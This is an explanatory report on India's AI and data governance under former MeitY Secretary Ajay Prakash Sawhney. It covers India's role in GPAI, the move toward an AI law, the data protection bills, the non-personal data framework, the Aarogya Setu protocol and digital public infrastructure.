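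Endorsing them committed India to little. Membership of GPAI carried no "legally binding rights or obligations under domestic or international law", according to the terms of reference published by the OECD, so India did not have to pass a law and nobody could take it to a tribunal for using an unfair or unsafe system. GPAI expected members to help pay for its secretariat, mainly through voluntary contributions, and to cover their own officials' travel. In return, India got a seat on the Council, the body of all members that took the major decisions, and could nominate up to three experts, according to IndiaAI. Those experts served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

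There is no evidence that Sawhney negotiated India's entry. Prasad announced it in a tweet, which India Global Business' *India joins global AI group as founding member* quotes. The official announcement, as reported in The Tribune's *India joins GPAI as founding member to support responsible, human-centric development*, does not name Sawhney. MeitY was the ministry responsible, so the papers very probably passed through his office.

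Sawhney is also hard to find in the records of GPAI's early meetings. RAISE 2020 included a session on GPAI's future, but the agenda lists no speakers for it. GPAI held its first summit online from Montreal on 3–4 December 2020, and its published highlights feature Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Council held its first meeting, at ministerial level, on the second day, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. A Secretary would therefore have attended as an adviser or a stand-in at most.

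### India in the chair

India's most visible work in GPAI came after Sawhney retired. In November 2022 India won the Council chair with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes, ahead of Canada and the United States, ETV Bharat reported. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister at MeitY, went to Tokyo for the symbolic handover. India would be incoming chair in 2023, lead chair in 2024 and outgoing chair in 2025, according to Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*.

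The members met in New Delhi on 12–14 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. More than 22,000 people attended, over 15,000 of them online, according to India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023). This was fewer than had used the RAISE platform. The programme had changed a good deal since RAISE. Sessions now covered security, generative AI and social risks, and at one on regulation there were calls to regulate AI within six months. All 29 members adopted a declaration on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Farming, healthcare and language remained themes, and Modi used the opening to promote India's coming AI mission.

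The ministers in New Delhi had also promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". Seven months later, on 3 July 2024, they met there again and agreed to merge GPAI with the OECD's work on AI. Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024) sets out the terms. All GPAI and OECD members would form one body under the GPAI name, based on the OECD principles, and the two expert groups would merge. New members, observers and work priorities would need consensus.

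GPAI thus gave up much of its independence, but the deal let India take part in the OECD's AI work on an "equal footing" without joining the OECD. The ministers also agreed on a much longer list of risks than anyone in the Indian government had offered in 2020, including malicious use, disinformation, harm to children and damage to the environment, and singled out "advanced AI systems".

The merged body has grown from 44 members at its first Council meeting (OECD, *GPAI Council Summary record 4 Dec 2024*, 2025) to 46 countries and the European Union (OECD, *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*). It remains a forum for research and discussion and cannot require India to regulate anything.

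### From guidelines to a possible law

At home, the government long preferred guidance to new law, much as MeitY's committee on skills and policy had advised in 2019. In January 2025 the ministry was seeking comments on a draft report on AI governance. The draft proposed a permanent committee to coordinate ministries and assess risks, and Indian datasets to reduce bias, according to Adgully's *MeitY extends deadline for AI governance guidelines feedback*. MeitY extended the comment deadline by a month, to 27 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation on report*.

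The final India AI Governance Guidelines followed later in 2025. They are based on broad principles such as trust and "people-first" governance, but also list misinformation, deepfakes, biased algorithms and unintended harm to society as specific dangers. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) summarises the main proposals. The government would look for gaps in existing law, for example on who is liable when an AI system causes harm, and set up a governance group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute. The guidelines covered much of what Sawhney's statements had left out, although guidelines alone give an injured person no new right to compensation.

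India used the language of RAISE 2020 again at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit's overall aim was to put AI "in the service of humanity" and advance inclusive growth, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). It also had a project called the Trusted AI Commons, to which GPAI planned to contribute through its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. On 20 February, MeitY hosted a GPAI Council meeting alongside the summit. Members discussed agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

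In the same month the government amended its existing internet rules to add a binding requirement on AI-generated content, including deepfakes. Online platforms must remove such content within three hours if a court or a competent authority flags it, as The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported. By July Krishnan, who holds Sawhney's old post, thought existing law had coped so far but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Officials could prepare a draft, but Krishnan would not predict when a law might appear.

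On 8 October 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that MeitY would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and that safety was "the most important point". According to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026), the paper was to be the basis for a "techno-legal" framework, one that combines legal duties with technical safeguards. Vaishnaw also wanted it to cover deepfakes and skills, and to ensure that nobody was left behind. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* also mentions psychological risks. Companies would carry much of the responsibility for preventing harm.

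Two weeks later, Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Only months earlier, the government had held that India did not yet need a law covering AI in every sector.

The paper missed its November deadline. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was still not out, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Its contents are therefore known only from what Vaishnaw asked for in October, but the ministry's reason for the delay suggests that the final version may focus more on the most capable models.

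## How did Sawhney's ministry govern data, and how did that bear on AI?

MeitY promoted AI and also wrote India's privacy law. It therefore had to serve both AI developers, who want large datasets they can share and combine, and the people described in the data, who need limits on who sees it, for what purpose and for how long. Firstpost (2019) reported that in May 2019 a MeitY joint secretary said India was ready for AI and that the first stage was the Supreme Court's ruling that privacy is a fundamental right. The official expected a data protection law very soon, but Parliament did not pass one until 2023, after Sawhney had retired, and its main duties do not apply until May 2027.

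### The personal data bill

The Supreme Court gave its privacy ruling in August 2017, two months into Sawhney's term. A committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, drafted a bill in 2018. The government introduced its own version, the Personal Data Protection Bill, in December 2019.

PRS Legislative Research, an independent research group, summarises the bill's main rules in its briefing *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019*. An organisation would normally need a person's consent to use their data. It could use the data only for a specific purpose, and could not collect or keep more than that purpose required. A new Data Protection Authority would supervise compliance, and violators would face fines of 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, or at least Rs 15 crore (150 million rupees).

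The state had more freedom, since it did not need consent to use personal data when providing a service or benefit. Srikrishna's committee had argued that consent means little when the state is the only supplier, because people who need the benefit cannot really refuse. That is a good argument for welfare payments, but the bill applied the exemption to commercial services too. PRS points out that a state-owned insurer could have skipped consent, unlike its private competitors. The central government could also exempt any of its agencies from the law on grounds such as security and public order. The 2018 draft had required a proper law with checks and balances for such exemptions, according to PSA Legal's *Personal Data Protection Bill 2019 versus 2018*.

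The bill provided for a "sandbox" in which firms could test AI and other new technology under looser rules. The bill also let the government order companies to hand over anonymised or non-personal data to help it target services.

A joint parliamentary committee spent two years on the bill and reported in December 2021. It wanted "fair, just, reasonable, and proportionate" procedures whenever the government exempted an agency from the bill, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary*, but it left the exemption in place. ISAS (2022), a South Asia institute in Singapore, concluded that the bill favoured state power over privacy.

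The parliamentary committee also tried to make the regulator more independent. Under the bill, a panel of three senior civil servants, including the Secretary of MeitY, would have recommended the Authority's members. The committee proposed adding the attorney general, an independent expert and the directors of two public institutes to the panel.

The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, five months after Sawhney's retirement, and started again with a shorter draft. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act followed a year later. The 2023 bill still relied on consent but let the state process personal data without it to provide benefits, services, licences and permits, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*. The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so it does not stop AI developers from training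 on much of what Indians post openly.

The government issued the detailed rules in 2025 and is phasing them in. The main ones take effect on 13 May 2027, according to Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. Since 13 November 2026, companies have been able to apply to become "consent managers", services through which people can give and withdraw consent. The Data Protection Board assesses applicants, who need a net worth of at least Rs 2 crore, according to Prokerala's *Personal data protection* (2026). But on 14 November, six months after MeitY advertised the posts, the Board had no chair or members, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

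### Sharing non-personal data

In September 2019 MeitY set up an eight-member committee on non-personal data, which is data that does not identify anyone, such as weather readings or anonymised taxi trips. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, chaired it. An additional secretary from the ministry served as convenor, and Sawhney was not a member.

The committee's first report, in July 2020, proposed that any organisation could ask a company for data for national security, for the public interest or to create a "level playing field" in business. Companies would have to share raw data for free, but could charge a fair price for heavily processed data and keep their algorithms to themselves, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*. If a company refused a request, a new Non-Personal Data Authority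 would decide. The Quint reported Gopalakrishnan as saying that companies would have to share raw data with the government too.

A startup that wants to train an AI model to predict traffic needs data on millions of journeys, which the large ride-hailing companies have. But those companies had paid to collect the data, and raw records can reveal a good deal about a business and its customers. The committee received more than 1,500 responses and rewrote the plan.

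The revised version, MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020), dropped compulsory sharing between businesses. Companies would have to share data only for "high-value datasets", which had to benefit the public. The process had four main steps:

1. Organisations handling data above a certain threshold would register and list the types of data they held. A hospital might list age, weight and symptoms, without giving any patient's details.
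2. A government body or non-profit would propose a dataset and apply to be its "trustee". The Authority would check that the dataset served the public, that enough of the community supported it and that the trustee could manage it.
3. The trustee would ask all the major holders of the data for specific items. Private companies would supply totals, averages and selected raw fields, but not complete datasets or their own inferences. They could charge for anonymising the data but not for collecting it.
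4. Any organisation registered in India could then ask the trustee for access, for a small fee. Individuals could not.

The Authority would step in only if a company refused the trustee's request. For a traffic dataset, ride-hailing companies might supply the start time, end time and location of each ride. For an obesity dataset, the health ministry might ask employers for their workers' body mass index and online shops for their sales of high-calorie food.

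The new version protected business secrets fairly well, since it excluded trade secrets and anything a company had inferred from its data. It protected less well against re-identification, which means working out whom anonymised data describes. The committee accepted that this was a real risk, particularly when someone combines several datasets. It proposed that organisations tell people about anonymisation when collecting their data and let them opt out. Re-identified data would come under the personal data law again.

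An opt-out requires individuals to act, and this one would not have covered data that a company had already anonymised. The committee's examples also show how hard it can be to anonymise data. A ride from the same address at the same time every morning may identify someone even without a name, as may a body mass index from a small office. Under the report's proposals, organisations would not have been liable for a vulnerability if they fixed it swiftly and followed standards, but this would have done little to help someone whose health record had already been exposed.

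The expert committee wanted a separate law and regulator for non-personal data. A year later the parliamentary committee recommended a single regulator for all data, because it thought personal and non-personal data could not be cleanly separated. It was probably right, since anonymised records can easily become personal again. But the expert committee had a good reason for wanting two regulators. One would concentrate on preventing harm and the other on getting value from data, while a single regulator would have had to do both.

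Neither plan became law. The 2023 Act covers only personal data, and *Decoding Non Personal Data and Its Governance* (Panwar and Gaur, 2026) still describes the framework for non-personal data as a proposal.

### The Aarogya Setu protocol

Sawhney's clearest personal act on data was an order setting rules for data from Aarogya Setu, the government's Covid-19 contact-tracing app. In March 2020 the government set up eleven emergency groups of officials, and Sawhney chaired the one on technology and data. He issued the order as chair on 11 May, The Hindu reported. MeitY later told Parliament that the chairperson had issued the order after a decision by the group, according to MeitY's *Aarogya Setu Data Accessibility and Sharing Protocol* (2022).

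The app sent each user's name, phone number, age, sex, profession and recent foreign travel to a government server at registration. After that, phones running the app recorded one another over Bluetooth and logged their own location every 15 minutes. These records normally stayed on the phone unless the user tested positive or reported symptoms that suggested infection. According to *Technology and Data Management* (2020), the slides for a briefing by Sawhney's Empowered Group 9, officials combined the past movements of infected people with the symptoms that others reported, to find places where the virus was probably spreading.

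Government of India's *The Aarogya Setu Data Access and Knowledge Sharing Protocol, 2020* (2020) set the following limits:

- The National Informatics Centre, which ran the app, could normally keep contact, location and symptom data for up to 180 days. It could keep names and other registration details for as long as the protocol lasted, but had to delete them within 30 days if the user asked.
- It could share personal data with health departments, disaster authorities and other ministries where "strictly necessary" for a health response. Those bodies could pass it to third parties on the same condition.
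- Indian universities and research bodies could apply for fully anonymised data. The principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, would appoint a committee to decide.
- The protocol would expire after six months unless Sawhney's group extended it.

The main objection was that none of this had a proper legal basis. In The Week's *Justice B.N. Srikrishna questions Aarogya Setu data collection protocol* (2020), Srikrishna called it "highly objectionable" for officials to issue such an order on their own authority. An unsigned critique, *Summary and Analysis of "Aarogya Setu Data Access and Knowledge Sharing Protocol, 2020"*, adds that the limits on use were too loose. "Health response" covered everything from contact tracing to medical research, so officials could call almost any use necessary. Singapore, by contrast, allowed only contact tracing. Other groups were more positive. In *Data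 Sharing and Access Protocol*, the digital rights organisation SFLC.in thanked the government for considering its concerns.

Sawhney answered many of the criticisms in an interview published on the day of the order (Mishra, 2020, *Facebook, WhatsApp seek more data than Aarogya Setu app*). He said that a law was "not necessary" because disaster management law was already in place and the priority was the epidemic. He said India needed location data because it was vast and had relatively few smartphones. He asked whether one should think about a person's privacy or about saving lives when that person could infect 50 others. He also said that WhatsApp and Facebook asked for far more access to people's phones than Aarogya Setu did.

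The figures Sawhney gave at the 11 May briefing may support part of this defence. The app had about 98 million users, but the server had received contact data from only about 13,000 of them, or roughly one in 7,500. The app had sent alerts to about 140,000 people and identified 697 possible hotspots. By these figures, most movement records stayed on people's phones, but the figures don't measure how many infections the app prevented.

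The comparison with WhatsApp is much weaker. People can refuse to use WhatsApp, but the government made Aarogya Setu mandatory on 1 May and did not make it voluntary until 17 May, according to MediaNama (2020). Sawhney also told Mishra that any data more than 30 days old was automatically erased, but that was true only of data on phones. At the briefing he said the server kept data for 45 days for people who took a test and for 60 days after recovery for those who had been infected, while the protocol allowed 180 days.

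Sawhney was also reluctant to publish the app's source code, which would let outsiders check how it worked. He said that 50,000 people might raise issues every day and that his team would spend too much time responding. The government published the code for the Android version about two weeks later.

In November 2020, MeitY extended the protocol to 10 May 2021. In an interim order of 25 January 2021, *Writ Petition No.7483 of 2020* (2021), the Karnataka High Court found nothing to show that the chairperson had the power to issue a binding order. It also noted that the app's privacy policy did not mention the protocol, so users could not have agreed to its terms for sharing data. The court barred the government from sharing data under the protocol without informed consent, but let the app keep collecting and using data as the privacy policy described, because users had agreed to that. These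 provisional findings supported the critics on the main legal point.

The government deleted the contact-tracing data with effect from 1 April 2021, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Protocol for Aarogya Setu Data* (2024). Neither this answer nor MeitY's 2022 answer covers what happened to the names and phone numbers.

### Government data and Bhashini

In February 2022, Sawhney's last month in office, MeitY published a draft India Data Accessibility and Use Policy. It would have made government data open by default, with a list of exceptions, and allowed departments to charge for datasets they had improved. Critics objected that this gave the state a reason to collect more data about people to sell, when India had no data protection law. In May, the ministry replaced the draft with one that dropped the plan to sell data and proposed a platform of non-personal datasets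 for researchers and startups. AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's data platform, now serves much of that purpose.

Public platforms such as Bhashini, the government's language platform, also supply data for AI. Modi launched Bhashini in July 2022, though MeitY had begun the work under Sawhney. Translation models learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages, and speech models learn from recordings with transcripts. Both kinds of data are plentiful for English but scarce for many Indian languages.

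Much of Bhashini's data comes from volunteers and universities. On a website called Bhasha Daan ("language donation"), volunteers record sentences, transcribe speech and check translations. Research groups such as AI4Bharat, at IIT Madras, build larger collections with paid translators and speakers. They use the data to train models that turn speech into text, translate it and read it aloud. One of AI4Bharat's models, IndicTrans2, translates between English and all 22 of India's officially listed languages. Government departments and companies can connect their own services to Bhashini's models, and a government chatbot uses them to answer farmers' questions about income support.

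Gopalakrishnan's committee had similarly suggested using shared data for translation and making the state government of Manipur the trustee for a Meitei language dataset. Bhashini shows that a public language project can make substantial progress without forcing companies to hand over data. This approach would be harder to use for traffic or medical records, which people cannot create on request. Donated data also raises privacy problems, because a voice can identify its owner and deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

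At a conference in December 2025, a government official said that AI now also helps Aadhaar, an older platform, catch duplicate enrolments and fake fingerprints or faces (Press Information Bureau, *Conference on "Harnessing AI and Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) for Viksit Bharat"*, 2025). Amitabh Nag, who runs Bhashini, told the same conference that standardised farm data could support personal advice for each farmer.

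Sawhney's views on these developments are unknown. ET Edge billed him as a speaker at its 2025 Datacon summit, but there appears to be no public recording, transcript or report of anything he has said about AI and digital public infrastructure since he retired.

### Platforms without a statute

India now promotes these platforms abroad and has signed cooperation agreements with at least 24 countries. Yet no Indian statute defines digital public infrastructure or its safeguards, as Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) argue in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*. Aadhaar has its own law and statutory authority, but non-profit companies run other platforms, including UPI and Digi Yatra, which lets air passengers board by face recognition. These companies have state backing but fall outside the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand documents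 from public bodies.

Digi Yatra is their best example of what can go wrong. The government said passengers' data stayed on their phones and was shared only with airports. In 2024, technical reporting alleged that the original app also sent data to cloud servers linked to a private vendor. No law had required an independent check before launch, and millions of people were already using the app.

The 2023 Act would not necessarily have caught this. It requires impact assessments and independent audits only from organisations that the government names as "significant data fiduciaries", and an organisation is not named automatically, even if the whole country depends on its platform.

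A legal definition would not solve every problem, since Aadhaar has a statute and still attracts criticism over privacy. A broad definition could also burden small projects with rules meant for national ones. The call for checks before launch is the stronger part of the argument, and such checks matter even more once a platform uses AI. Hans Wijayasuriya, a Sri Lankan official, told India's AI summit in February 2026 that governments adding AI to such platforms needed bias detection, explainable systems and human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

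In May 2026 the government's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, said the legal framework for data sharing was still evolving, according to Rediff's *Digital Access, Data Governance Remain Challenges For India's DPI* (2026). He added that many elderly people, and people with poor connections or low literacy, still struggled to use digital services. The government could require regular audits fairly quickly by naming the largest platforms as significant data fiduciaries. It would probably take a new law to open the companies that run these platforms to information requests and to make them prove before launch that a system works as described.
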